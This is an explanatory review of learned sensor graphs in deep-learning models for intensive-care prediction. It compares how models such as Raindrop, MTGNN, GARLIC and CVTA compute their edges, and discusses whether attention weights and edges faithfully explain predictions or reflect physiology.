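# Learned sensor graphs in clinical time-series models: whether they explain predictions and what clinicians can conclude from them

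## What a learned sensor graph is, and three things an edge could mean

A learned sensor graph is a network that some deep-learning models construct while they learn to predict a patient's outcome from intensive-care data. Each node stands for one sensor, which here means any variable measured repeatedly, whether a bedside signal such as heart rate or a laboratory test such as potassium. Each edge runs from one sensor to another and has a weight, a number that scales how much information the first sensor's node sends to the second's. The model learns these weights from the records of past patients during training, along with its other parameters, so the graph is not drawn by hand.

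Researchers use such models to predict death, a long hospital stay, or sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages tissue and organs. They often present the graph as an explanation of the predictions, and some treat its edges as findings about disease. In *Graph-Guided Network for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Time Series*, Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2021) trained one such model, Raindrop, on hospital records and compared the average graphs of patients with and without sepsis. One of the edges that differed most ran from respiration rate to potassium. The researchers called this dependency important to the early prediction of sepsis, but added that such observations could be biased and still needed confirmation from healthcare professionals.

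### Intensive-care records as data

An intensive-care record resembles a mostly empty spreadsheet with a row for each hour and a column for each sensor. A bedside monitor supplies heart rate all day, but a potassium value appears only when someone orders a blood test. In the records assembled for *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), most vital signs had hourly updates and most laboratory values daily ones. Readings from different sensors therefore rarely line up in time, and a sensor may have many readings for one patient and none for another. Blanks can also be informative, because the decision to order a test reflects what staff already suspect (informative sampling).

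Many prediction methods require a table with no missing values. Researchers can fill the gaps with estimates, or they can design a model that works directly with the incomplete readings. Raindrop is a model of the second kind, based on the assumption that the sensors with a reading at a given moment indicate how the others are behaving.

Three public data sources recur in this field. P12 comes from a 2012 competition to predict death in hospital, run by PhysioNet, a repository of physiological data. *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (Silva, Moody and colleagues, 2012) describes 12,000 adult stays, each covering the first 48 hours in intensive care, with 37 variables recorded over time. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same patients to predict whether the hospitalization would last longer than three days, so two papers reporting results "on P12" may have predicted different outcomes.

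P19 comes from the 2019 sepsis competition. Reyna and colleagues published the records of 40,336 patients from two American hospital systems, with eight vital signs and 26 laboratory values, and held back another 24,819 records for scoring. They labelled a patient as having sepsis if staff suspected an infection, which the organisers inferred from blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, and a standard organ failure score rose by two points within a day at around the same time. The onset is whichever came first. Zhang and colleagues removed very short and very long records, which left 38,803 patients, and had the model predict sepsis within the next six hours.

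MIMIC is a database from which research groups choose their own patients, sensors and outcomes. The current version, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), holds 94,458 intensive-care stays of 65,366 people at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. Its predecessor, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers over forty thousand patients at the same hospital from 2001 to 2012. The MIMIC-IV documentation warns that the data reflect the quirks of routine practice. Beth Israel Deaconess is also one of the two hospital systems behind the public part of P19, so finding an edge in both P19 and MIMIC is a weaker test of it than finding it in two unconnected hospitals.

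The table shows P12 and P19 as Zhang and colleagues prepared them, with the scores that Raindrop reached on each, averaged over five runs.

| | P12 | P19 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,988 | 38,803 |
| Sensors | 36 | 34 |
| Positive label | hospitalization longer than three days | sepsis within six hours |
| Patients with the positive label | about 93% | about 4% |
| Readings missing | 88.4% | 94.9% |
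| Raindrop's AUROC | 72.1 | 87.0 |
| Raindrop's AUPRC | 97.0 | 51.8 |

AUROC and AUPRC both measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, here on a scale from 0 to 100. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 50 on any dataset. AUPRC uses the list of patients ranked from highest to lowest risk. For each patient who had the outcome, it takes everyone from the top of the list down to and including that patient and calculates the share who had the outcome. The score is the average of those shares.

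Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive patients in the data, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains. That share is about 4% on P19 and about 93% on P12, so Raindrop's AUPRC is far above chance on P19 (51.8%) but only a little above it on P12 (97.0%).

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that a rare outcome is not in itself a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, although many papers prefer it in that case. If a model ranks a patient with sepsis just below one without, correcting their order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top. The choice between them therefore depends on whether mistakes among the highest-risk patients matter most for the intended use. Both metrics measure how well the model ranks patients, not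 how much the graph contributed to that ranking.

### Messages and attention

A simple model might have three sensors: heart rate, respiration rate and potassium. Each sensor is a node in the graph, and the model keeps an internal representation of each node, normally a list of numbers but here a single number for simplicity. At ten o'clock the monitor records a fast pulse and fast breathing, but the last potassium result is four hours old. The model turns the two new readings into messages, say 2.0 from respiration rate and 1.0 from heart rate, and sends both along the edges to potassium.

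Attention weights, which the model computes afresh from the input, determine how much each message counts. If respiration rate gets a weight of 0.8 and heart rate 0.2, the potassium node receives 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.8 and updates its number. This update involves no new blood test. The model stores the number under the name "potassium", but it need not resemble the patient's potassium level. After one or more rounds of messages, a final step, the readout, combines the numbers of all three nodes into a risk of sepsis. Zitnik Lab's *Graph-Guided Networks For Irregular & Complex Time Series* likens each reading to a raindrop that hits a surface and sends ripples across it, which is why the model is called Raindrop.

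The general scheme is called message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) formulated it to predict the properties of molecules. Each node sums the messages from its neighbours and updates itself, and after a set number of rounds a readout produces the prediction. Those graphs had an independent basis that a learned sensor graph lacks, because chemists know which atoms share a bond before training starts.

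In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced what became the standard form of attention on graphs. They computed a coefficient for each pair of neighbouring nodes and rescaled the coefficients so that those entering a node add up to one. They described a coefficient as indicating the importance of one node's features to another, and suggested that analysing the weights might help with interpretability. "Importance" here means a share in a weighted sum at one node, computed some steps before the prediction. Raindrop starts with every sensor connected to every other and averages attention weights over time to get its edge weights, so the meaning of its edges is ambiguous in the same way.

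### Three readings of one edge

Suppose the edge from respiration rate to potassium has a large weight in a trained model. A reader could take this to mean that the model passes information along the edge, that the prediction depends on the edge, or that breathing and potassium are coupled in the patient's body.

The most modest claim about an edge is that the model passes information along it. This is also the easiest claim to check. Checking it requires the trained weights and the code that uses them, but no further clinical data.

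An edge can carry a message without the prediction depending on it. In the three-sensor model, if the readout multiplies the potassium node's number by zero, the message still moves that number to 1.8, but the predicted risk of sepsis doesn't change. In a milder and probably more common case, the readout also uses the respiration node directly, so the message to potassium only repeats information the readout already has. To establish dependence, researchers have to intervene on the model. In an erasure test, they remove the inputs or edges that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. In a substitution test, they replace the whole learned graph with a fixed, random or empty one and measure the change in performance.

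A coupling in the body is even harder to establish, but in this case it is easy to believe in. Fast breathing clears carbon dioxide, which makes the blood less acidic, which tends to move potassium out of the blood and into cells. A doctor who sees an edge from respiration rate to potassium may well think of this mechanism. But suppose the readout uses only the potassium node, and fast breathing is a warning sign of sepsis in the training data. The edge is then the only path by which respiration rate can reach the risk score, so training gives it a large weight, and deleting it would ruin the predictions. This would happen even if breathing had no effect on potassium, because the node labelled "potassium" also relays information about respiration rate to the readout. Evidence for a coupling has to come from outside the model: from patient measurements that account for other causes, from other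 hospitals, and best of all from studies in which researchers deliberately change one quantity and measure the other.

Two sensors can also be coupled in the body without having an edge in the graph. Raindrop prunes the half of the edges with the lowest weights during training. With 34 sensors, that removes 578 of the 1,156 possible edges, counting those from a sensor to itself, regardless of how many sensors interact in the body. A coupling that is equally strong in all patients may also be of little use for predicting who will develop sepsis. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that a weight of zero means no exchange of information between two sensors, "indicating that the two sensors are unrelated". The natural reading of that phrase is that the sensors themselves are unrelated, which does not follow from a lack of exchange within the model.

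The published edge from respiration rate to potassium shows how easily one interpretation of an edge can be mistaken for another. Zhang and colleagues averaged edge weights separately for 173 test patients with sepsis and 3,708 without, then selected the 50 edges with the largest differences. Those differences are evidence about how information moves inside the model for different patients. Their comment on the edge is about its importance to prediction, which is a stronger claim, and a clinician who sees the edge in a figure about sepsis is likely to interpret it as a claim about physiology.

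### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations of other kinds of model have similar problems, and the usual terms for describing them come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same terms and follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

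An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A sepsis model might have a heavy edge from lactate to blood pressure, which an intensive-care doctor would find sensible because both change when the circulation fails. If deleting the edge changes no patient's predicted risk, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The model might also have a heavy edge from alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme found in the liver and bone, to body temperature. Suppose the doctor can't make sense of this edge, but deleting it moves hundreds of patients from high risk to low. The edge is then implausible, but faithful as an account of what drives the prediction. It may also be more useful than the first edge, because it points to something odd in the model or the data that should be investigated.

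Asking doctors whether a graph makes sense therefore cannot show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who is told that a model predicts a defendant will reoffend, and who believes the reasons given for the prediction. A doctor who changes a treatment because of a convincing edge would be in much the same position.

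Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other, and they give attention as an example of a method whose reputation for interpretability went beyond the evidence. By their argument, this worry applies to sensor graphs too, even though the graph is part of the model, whereas many explanations come from a separate method applied afterwards. Clinical studies have tested explanations inconsistently. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, reviewed 89 publications and found that it was not common practice to validate explanations with clinicians or evaluate them quantitatively.

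Faithfulness concerns the model, so even a perfectly faithful edge may not reflect physiology, as the potassium relay shows. A reader of a sensor graph should ask questions in order and stop if the graph fails one, starting with how the model computed the edge weights and whether a large weight goes with a large influence. The reader should then ask whether the predictions change when researchers delete edges or replace the graph. If they do, the next question is whether the same edges return when researchers retrain the model from a different random starting point, or seed. A difference between patients with and without sepsis deserves attention only for edges that pass these checks. The reader can then ask what besides physiology, such as the staff's test-ordering habits, might have produced the difference, and what evidence from outside the model would confirm it.

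## How models compute their edges

The formula that produces an edge weight limits what the weight can mean. Some models give every patient the same graph, so their edges cannot describe an individual. Others compute a graph for each patient but base each edge on only part of the record, such as the readings from one of the two sensors it connects, or the times when staff took measurements. The models also differ in their training objectives and in how much information can reach the prediction without passing through an edge.

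### Raindrop step by step

Raindrop builds a separate graph for each patient, but every graph starts with all possible edges, each with a weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues assumed no medical knowledge at this stage, though they note that a user could add some.

Suppose a monitor records a respiration rate at eight o'clock. Call respiration rate sensor u and potassium sensor v. Raindrop first turns the reading x into an embedding, a short list of numbers that the later steps can work with:

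hᵤ = σ(x Rᵤ)

Rᵤ is a list of four numbers that the model learns for respiration rate and uses for all patients. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All four entries of the embedding come from one measured value.

The model then computes an attention weight for the path from respiration rate to potassium:

αᵤᵥ = σ(hᵤ D [rᵥ, p])

Here rᵥ and p are lists of 16 numbers. The model learns rᵥ for the receiving sensor, and p encodes the time of the reading. The brackets join the two lists end to end, and D is a learned table that lets the joined list be multiplied with the embedding. The result is the attention weight, a single number between 0 and 1. Because each receiving sensor has its own rᵥ, the same respiration reading can have a weight of 0.8 for potassium and 0.2 for lactate.

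If nobody measured potassium at eight o'clock, Raindrop uses the message from respiration rate to estimate an embedding for it:

hᵥ = σ(hᵤ wᵤ wᵥᵀ αᵤᵥ eᵤᵥ)

The learned vector wᵤ reduces the respiration embedding to one number, and wᵥ turns that number into a message with one value for each entry of the potassium embedding. The model then scales this message by the attention weight αᵤᵥ, which applies only to this moment, and the edge weight eᵤᵥ, which is the same at all times. A picture of the graph shows only eᵤᵥ, although wᵤ and wᵥ also affect the size of the message.

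Finally, the model updates the edge:

new eᵤᵥ = old eᵤᵥ × average of αᵤᵥ over all the times when u sends v a message

If a patient has three respiration readings with attention weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. The old edge weight was 1, so the new one is also 0.5. A patient whose three attention weights were all 0.5 would get the same edge weight, so it doesn't show that the first patient's attention weights fell to 0.1 by the third reading.

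Raindrop applies this procedure in two layers, and the second layer starts from the edge weights of the first. If an edge has a weight of 0.5 after the first layer and its average attention in the second is 0.4, its final weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Between the layers, the model permanently removes the weaker half of the edges. It ranks edges separately for each patient, so it can remove different edges for different patients.

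The model combines each sensor's embeddings from all time points into one list of numbers, using another set of attention weights that apply to time points instead of sensors. It joins the lists for all sensors end to end, adds fixed attributes such as age, and passes the result to a small network that outputs the risk.

### The similarity penalty

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Raindrop's loss has two parts:

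loss = prediction error + 0.02 × average difference between patients' graphs

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. For the other part of the loss, the model compares each edge's weight between every pair of patients in the current batch and averages the differences. Comparing patients only within a batch saves computation.

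If edge weights typically differed by 0.2 between patients (for example, 0.5 in one and 0.3 in another), the penalty would add about 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 to the loss. By comparison, a model that gave every patient a risk of 50% would have a prediction error of 0.69. The penalty is therefore small, but it can still determine the weight of an edge that hardly affects the predictions, because nothing else in the loss acts on that edge.

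Zhang and colleagues say the penalty is meant to encourage similar graphs for similar patients, but its formula treats every pair of patients alike, regardless of how similar they are. On P19, each batch held 64 records with the sepsis label and 64 without, so the penalty also discourages differences between the graphs of these two groups.

### What Raindrop's equations settle

The first layer calculates the attention weight from respiration rate to potassium using the respiration reading, the time, and numbers that are the same for all patients. It does not use a potassium reading. Two patients with identical respiration rates at identical times therefore get the same edge weight, even if potassium rises with respiration rate in one and falls in the other. This means the weight cannot measure how the two signals move together in a given patient. If septic patients have a different average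 edge weight from respiration rate to potassium, the cause may simply be that they breathe faster.

When several sensors have a reading at the same moment, Raindrop rescales their attention weights with a softmax, a function that turns a set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for respiration rate then depends on the other sensors' readings too. These could include potassium's, if potassium has a reading at that moment and its edge to itself counts. But that reading would only affect how attention is divided among the sensors, and no term in the formula compares the movements of potassium and respiration rate.

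The rescaling also makes the edge weight depend on how many sensors have a reading at once. The softmax works on attention weights that already lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart it can push them. With eight simultaneous readings, each sensor's share must lie between 0.05 and 0.28, whereas a sensor that reports alone can have any weight up to 1. Most vital signs in P19 have hourly values, so many sensors usually report at the same time.

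By the second layer, the embeddings already contain messages from the first layer. The respiration node may have received information from potassium, and the new attention weight can reflect it. But the formula still uses the fixed list rᵥ for the receiving node, and rᵥ does not change with the patient's potassium.

The chosen pruning rate determines how sparse the finished graphs are. Each P19 graph kept 578 edges at a rate of 50%, but would have kept about 116 at 90%.

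The published graphs may not come from exactly these equations. In the README for the released code, Zhang and colleagues describe the edge update as they do in the paper, as a combination of the previous layer's edge weight and the attention weights at all time steps. But the paper gives two different sizes for wᵤ, so the code must depart from one of them. In the main text, wᵤ has as many entries as the embedding hᵤ, which has four. In the appendix, it has one entry per sensor, which makes 34 on P19, and a list of 34 numbers cannot multiply a list of four in the way the message formula requires.

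The treatment of missing values matters more for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues fed the model a zero wherever a value was missing. The first formula turns a zero into an embedding with four entries, each 0.5, which the attention formula can use as input. Unless the code skips missing values, tests that nobody ordered also contribute to the edge weights. Anyone interpreting a particular Raindrop graph would need to check the source code to see whether it skips them.

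### One graph for all patients

Other models learn a single matrix of edge weights and use it for every patient. An edge in such a graph can reflect a pattern across the training data, but it cannot differ between patients with and without sepsis unless researchers train a separate model for each group.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced an influential design of this kind called MTGNN, a general forecasting model that they also tested on road traffic. It learns two lists of numbers for each sensor, here m and n, and computes the edge between sensors u and v from their products:

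aᵤᵥ = ReLU(tanh(c (mᵤ·nᵥ − nᵤ·mᵥ)))

The constant c controls how quickly the weights approach their maximum, tanh limits the result to the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the two products are 0.7 and 0.2 and c is 1, the weight is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. For the edge in the opposite direction, the subtraction is reversed and gives −0.5, so the weight is zero. The model then keeps only the few strongest edges of each sensor, and the researchers choose how many.

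MTGNN cannot have edges in both directions between a pair of sensors. Wu and colleagues chose this design because they expected a change at one node to cause a change at another, as in traffic flow. The assumption fits the body less well. Carbon dioxide in the blood drives breathing, and breathing removes carbon dioxide. MTGNN can represent only one of these effects, so a one-way edge in its graph is no evidence that the influence runs one way.

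The weights in MTGNN come from learned lists, and no readings enter the formula directly. Shang, Chen and Bi (2021), in *Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series*, instead computed the edges from the data. Their model, GTS, condenses the entire training series of each sensor into a list of features, zᵤ for sensor u. A small network then takes the features of two sensors and returns a probability:

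θᵤᵥ = network(zᵤ, zᵥ)

During training, GTS draws random graphs from these probabilities. A value of 0.8 means that the model uses the edge in about 80% of the draws, whereas a value in Raindrop measures how strongly the model uses a connection. GTS uses both sensors' data to compute each probability, unlike the first layer of Raindrop. But its input is one long set of series, such as the traffic speeds on a road network over several months. Intensive-care data consist of thousands of short records, so anyone applying GTS to them has to decide how to merge the patients' records into one series per sensor.

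A recent model for intensive care also uses one matrix for all patients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, first fill each gap with an estimate that starts at the sensor's last value and drifts towards its average as time passes. For each sensor, the model then summarises a short window of recent time steps in a list E. The matrix W mixes these summaries:

new state of v = sum over all sensors u of Wᵥᵤ Eᵤ

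Training can set each entry of W to any value, including a negative one. The entries in a row also need not add up to 1, so a GARLIC edge is not a share of a total.

Wang and colleagues call this a time-lagged graph, but an edge does not establish that a change in one sensor precedes a change in the other. The window includes the current moment, and the model merges all the time steps in it before applying W. An edge from lactate to blood pressure could therefore reflect lactate values from several hours ago, the present value, or a mixture.

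GARLIC uses the same edges for every patient, but its explanations can differ considerably between patients. For each patient, it computes attention weights over sensors and over time, then traces them back through W to give every reading an importance score.

### Graphs that change with the patient or the hour

Hajisafi, Siampou and colleagues (2024), in *WaveGNN*, combined a shared graph with a personal one:

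A = α × personal matrix + (1 − α) × shared matrix

WaveGNN combines a matrix of edge weights shared by all patients with a personal matrix for each patient. It computes the shared matrix by comparing learned lists of numbers, one for each sensor, much as MTGNN does. For the personal matrix, it summarises each sensor's readings in the patient's record and computes attention between the summaries. The personal matrix gets a share α of the combined weight, which the model learns during training, and the shared matrix gets the rest. If α is 0.6 and an edge has a shared weight of 0.1, its combined weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 for a patient with a personal weight of 0.5, and 0.10 for a patient with a personal weight of 0.1. The model then sets a fixed percentage of the smallest entries to zero, as Raindrop does.

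Both sensors' readings enter the personal part, so a WaveGNN edge, unlike a first-layer Raindrop edge, can depend on a combination of the two signals. It can also depend on fixed attributes such as age, gender and type of intensive-care unit, because WaveGNN uses them to compute every sensor's starting state, to which it adds the summary of the readings. Two patients with the same readings can therefore have different edges because one of them is older.

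A patient's graph can also change over the course of a stay. MTFP-DG, the model that Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical irregular multivariate time series forecasting*, describe, divides the first 24 hours of a stay into hourly intervals and builds a graph for each, so every patient has 24 graphs. For each sensor and hour, the model combines a summary of the readings with a description of their rhythms, and derives from this a source list s and a target list t. The weights in the row of sensor i come from comparing its source list with the target lists of all the sensors:

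Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ReLU(sᵢ·tⱼ)

ReLU turns all negative scores into zero, but the softmax that follows gives even a score of zero a positive weight, so no edge can be absent. If one score in a row of 34 sensors is 3 and the others are all zero, the strongest edge gets a weight of about 0.38 and each of the others gets 0.019. Liu and colleagues describe the learned matrices as typically sparse, but by this formula, cells that look empty in a heat map still contain small weights.

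When the model updates its nodes, row i of the matrix determines what sensor i receives from the others, so Aᵢⱼ scales the information that goes from sensor j to sensor i. Liu and colleagues interpret Aᵢⱼ as an edge in the opposite direction, from i to j. An arrow that a clinician reads as "urea to lactate" in such a graph therefore represents information that went from lactate to urea.

Some models have no explicit graph, but their attention weights form a table of sensors by sensors that people interpret in the same way. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that forecasts each sensor's next value from a short summary of the patient's recent state. For each sensor, the summary contains the latest value, the time since that value, the slope between the last two values, and markers for whether these exist. One set of attention weights applies to the latest values and another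 to the slopes. For the latest values, the weight that sensor g has in the forecast of sensor f is:

weight = softmax over g of (q_f · k_g / √D)

The lists q_f and k_g both have length D. The list q_f is the same for all patients, while k_g depends on the time since staff last measured g, how far ahead the forecast looks, and whether the record contains any value of g. Neither list depends on the measured value of g, so if two patients had their blood tests at the same times, lactate gets the same attention weight in both, even if one has a lactate of 1 and the other a dangerous 9. Differences between patients in the attention table can therefore only come from the timing and presence of measurements. The measured value still affects the forecast, because the model later multiplies it by the weight.

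A first-layer Raindrop edge does not depend on the receiving sensor's readings, except through competition among simultaneous readings, while CVTA's attention does not depend on either sensor's values. A strong connection between the same two sensors in both models would therefore not mean that the models had learned the same relationship.

### What training rewards

Raindrop and WaveGNN learn their graphs by predicting an outcome label such as sepsis, so their edges develop in whatever way helps separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not. MTGNN, GTS, MTFP-DG and CVTA learn by forecasting future sensor values, without outcome labels. Their graphs may suggest which sensors help predict each other, but they cannot explain a sepsis prediction, because these models do not make one.

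The same design can be trained for either purpose. To compare MTGNN with Raindrop, Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps in the records with averages, added a classifier to MTGNN, and trained the whole model on the outcome label. A reader who sees an "MTGNN graph" therefore has to find out how the model was trained.

GARLIC has a combined objective:

loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × sum of absolute edge weights + λ₂ × prediction error

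The reconstruction error measures how well the model reproduces the observed readings from its internal states. The sum of absolute edge weights penalises large entries of W and pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Wang and colleagues alternate between reconstruction and classification during training to keep the two goals from interfering with each other. Having two goals also makes the edges harder to interpret. An edge that helps to reconstruct missing creatinine values from urea may be of no use in predicting death, and the finished matrix does not show which goal an edge served.

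The way a forecasting loss weights errors also influences the graph. In CVTA, every observed reading counts equally in the average error, so a sensor with 24 readings a day counts 24 times as much as one with a single daily reading. MTFP-DG gives more weight to errors further in the future, which favours connections that help predict slow trends. Both choices are legitimate, but each would change the edges even with the same patients.

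Shang and colleagues state that the purpose of their graph is to improve forecasts, "rather than identifying causal relationship of the series or recovering the ground-truth graph". In their view, forecast accuracy is the only measure of a learned graph's quality. They note that even for traffic, where a map of the roads exists, the road network is not necessarily the graph that gives the best forecasts. Clinicians have no such map, and of two learned graphs, the one that forecasts better could match physiology less closely.

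Researchers can push a learned graph towards what they already believe by using an optional loss term in GTS, which penalises edges for departing from a graph the user supplies. Shang and colleagues say this makes the model more robust, which may well be true for forecasting. But if the supplied graph contained known physiological links, finding them in the learned graph would not confirm them, because the loss term favours them.

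### Routes around the graph

In all of these models, information about a sensor can affect the output without crossing an edge to another sensor. In Raindrop, a respiration reading enters the respiration node directly, and the classifier receives the final state of every node, so respiration rate can raise the predicted risk even if all its edges to other sensors are removed. On P19, the classifier also receives age, gender, the time between hospital and intensive-care admission, the type of unit and the length of stay. Raindrop also attaches the time of each reading to its embedding, so the classifier can learn from the timing of tests independently of their results.

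WaveGNN also joins the states of all its nodes before the prediction. Its residual connection, which adds a step's input to its output, carries each node's earlier state past the message-passing step. MTGNN has residual connections too, as well as other shortcuts to the output, and its message-passing formula keeps a fixed share of each sensor's original state. In GTS, one term of the update uses each series' own past and no edges.

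GARLIC comes closest to sending everything through the graph. Its update has no separate term for a sensor's own state, so even a sensor's own history must pass through W, via the diagonal entry that connects the sensor to itself. But attention across sensors then combines all the signals using weights outside W, so heart rate and lactate can jointly raise the predicted risk of death without any edge between them.

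A forecaster has a particularly easy route, because the best guess for a sensor's next value is often close to its last one. Joshi and Hauskrecht built this into CVTA:

forecast = last value + correction from latest values + correction from slopes

The attention weights affect only the two corrections. If a patient's sodium was 140 and the model forecasts 141, the attention accounts only for the difference of 1. Joshi and Hauskrecht also combined CVTA with larger forecasting models by taking a weighted average of the two forecasts. In two combinations on intensive-care data, CVTA's share was between 30% and 50%, so at least half of the weight was on the larger model's forecast, which does not depend on the attention table.

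The table compares the seven designs. "Own state" means information that a sensor's node keeps about itself.

| Model | What the edge weight depends on | Differs between patients? | What training rewards | Main routes around edges between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrop | sender's readings and their times; other simultaneous readings | yes | outcome prediction; similar graphs | own state, fixed attributes, reading times |
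| MTGNN | learned lists for each sensor | no | forecasts | own state, shortcuts to the output |
| GTS | both sensors' entire training series | no | forecasts; optionally, agreement with a given graph | own past |
| GARLIC | freely learned matrix | no | reconstruction, outcome prediction, small weights | diagonal of the matrix, then attention across sensors |
| WaveGNN | both sensors' readings, fixed attributes, learned lists | yes | outcome prediction | own state, fixed attributes |
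| MTFP-DG | summaries and rhythms of both sensors | yes, and between hours | forecasts | own state |
| CVTA | time since measurement, forecast distance, whether a value exists | yes, through timing and presence only | forecasts | last value |

In MTFP-DG, the share of weight that bypasses the graph can be calculated from the formulas. The weights in each row of the hourly matrix add up to 1. Before passing messages, the model adds 1 for the sensor's connection to itself and then rescales, which here halves every weight. A sensor's own state therefore gets at least half of the total weight, leaving at most half for all the other sensors combined. The edge of 0.38 in the earlier example scales its message by 0.19.

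Most of the hourly graphs appear not to affect the forecast. Liu and colleagues compute the forecast from each sensor's state in the last of the 24 hours. That state contains information from earlier hours, but the model gathers it separately for each sensor, before it uses any graph. The version they tested has a single round of message passing, so only the last hour's graph affects the forecast. For their explanations, however, they average the graphs of all 24 hours, although by their own equations the other 23 could change completely without altering any forecast value.

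## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

How much an edge affects the predicted risk depends on its weight, the size of the message that the weight multiplies, the other messages that reach the same node, and what the model does afterwards. An edge with a large weight can therefore have almost no effect, and one with a small weight can determine the prediction.

### From weight to effect

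Suppose a trained model has an edge from respiration rate to potassium with a weight of 0.9, and an edge from lactate to potassium with a weight of 0.2. Each weight multiplies another learned quantity, which a picture of the graph leaves out. Suppose also that a full-strength message would raise the risk score by 0.1 if it came from respiration rate and by 2 if it came from lactate. The respiration edge then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the lactate edge contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. In a figure, the respiration edge would be four and a half times as thick, although the lactate edge adds more than four times as much to the score. In Raindrop, that other quantity comes from the vectors wᵤ and wᵥ and from everything between the message and the output.

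*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) proves that, in a simple text classifier, the sensitivity of the output to a word equals the word's attention weight times learned matrices that attention maps don't show. Although the weight is always positive, the product can be negative, so a heavily weighted word can lower the prediction. Similarly, a thick edge in a sepsis graph may carry a message that lowers the predicted risk.

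Messages from different sensors can cancel each other. If respiration rate adds 0.4 to the potassium node's value and heart rate subtracts 0.4, the two edges have no joint effect, though deleting only one of them would change the value. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) found this problem in rollout, a method that traces inputs through a model by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Rollout ignores signs, so contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score.

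Later steps can cancel a message, as when the readout multiplies a node's number by zero, or compensate for its absence. Suppose lactate and blood pressure both send a node the message 1.0, with softmax weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so that the node receives 1.0. If a researcher deletes the lactate edge and the softmax rescales the rest, blood pressure gets a weight of 1 and the node still receives 1.0, so the deletion has no effect even though lactate supplied most of the original message. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this compensation self-repair in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*.

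Node names also become misleading after the first layer. In the three-sensor model, the potassium node received 1.6 from respiration rate and 0.2 from heart rate. If its own blood test adds another 0.2, its value is 2.0, and only a tenth of that comes from potassium. In the next layer, most of what an edge from potassium to lactate passes on therefore comes from respiration rate, although the edge's name mentions only potassium and lactate.

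### The attention debate

Researchers who study language models debated these problems before sensor graphs became common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that early studies treated attention weights as direct explanations, partly because the patterns looked sensible, such as weights that linked verbs to their objects.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on tasks such as rating film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Their main model was a recurrent network that read each text word by word in both directions, carrying information from one word to the next. An attention layer then took a weighted average of the resulting word representations, and a final step turned the average into a prediction.

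One experiment compared the attention weights with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. For the recurrent model, the average correlation between the two rankings of words was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means identical order. Attention agreed about as poorly with a second measure, the change in the output after deleting a word. On nearly all the datasets, the deletion measure agreed better with the gradient than with attention.

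In another experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. The model rated one film review strongly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". A different set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same rating, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In the text classification tasks, they often found weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They argued that such alternative weights are equally plausible as explanations, so the original weights do not show that particular words caused the prediction.

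Diabetes was an exception, because shuffling the weights often changed the model's positive predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words, when present, indicate diabetes almost unmistakably, so the prediction depends on the weight they receive. They also cautioned that gradients are not a ground truth, and that unimportant words may add noise to the correlations.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights by erasure. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's answer changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the answer of their main model, which typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

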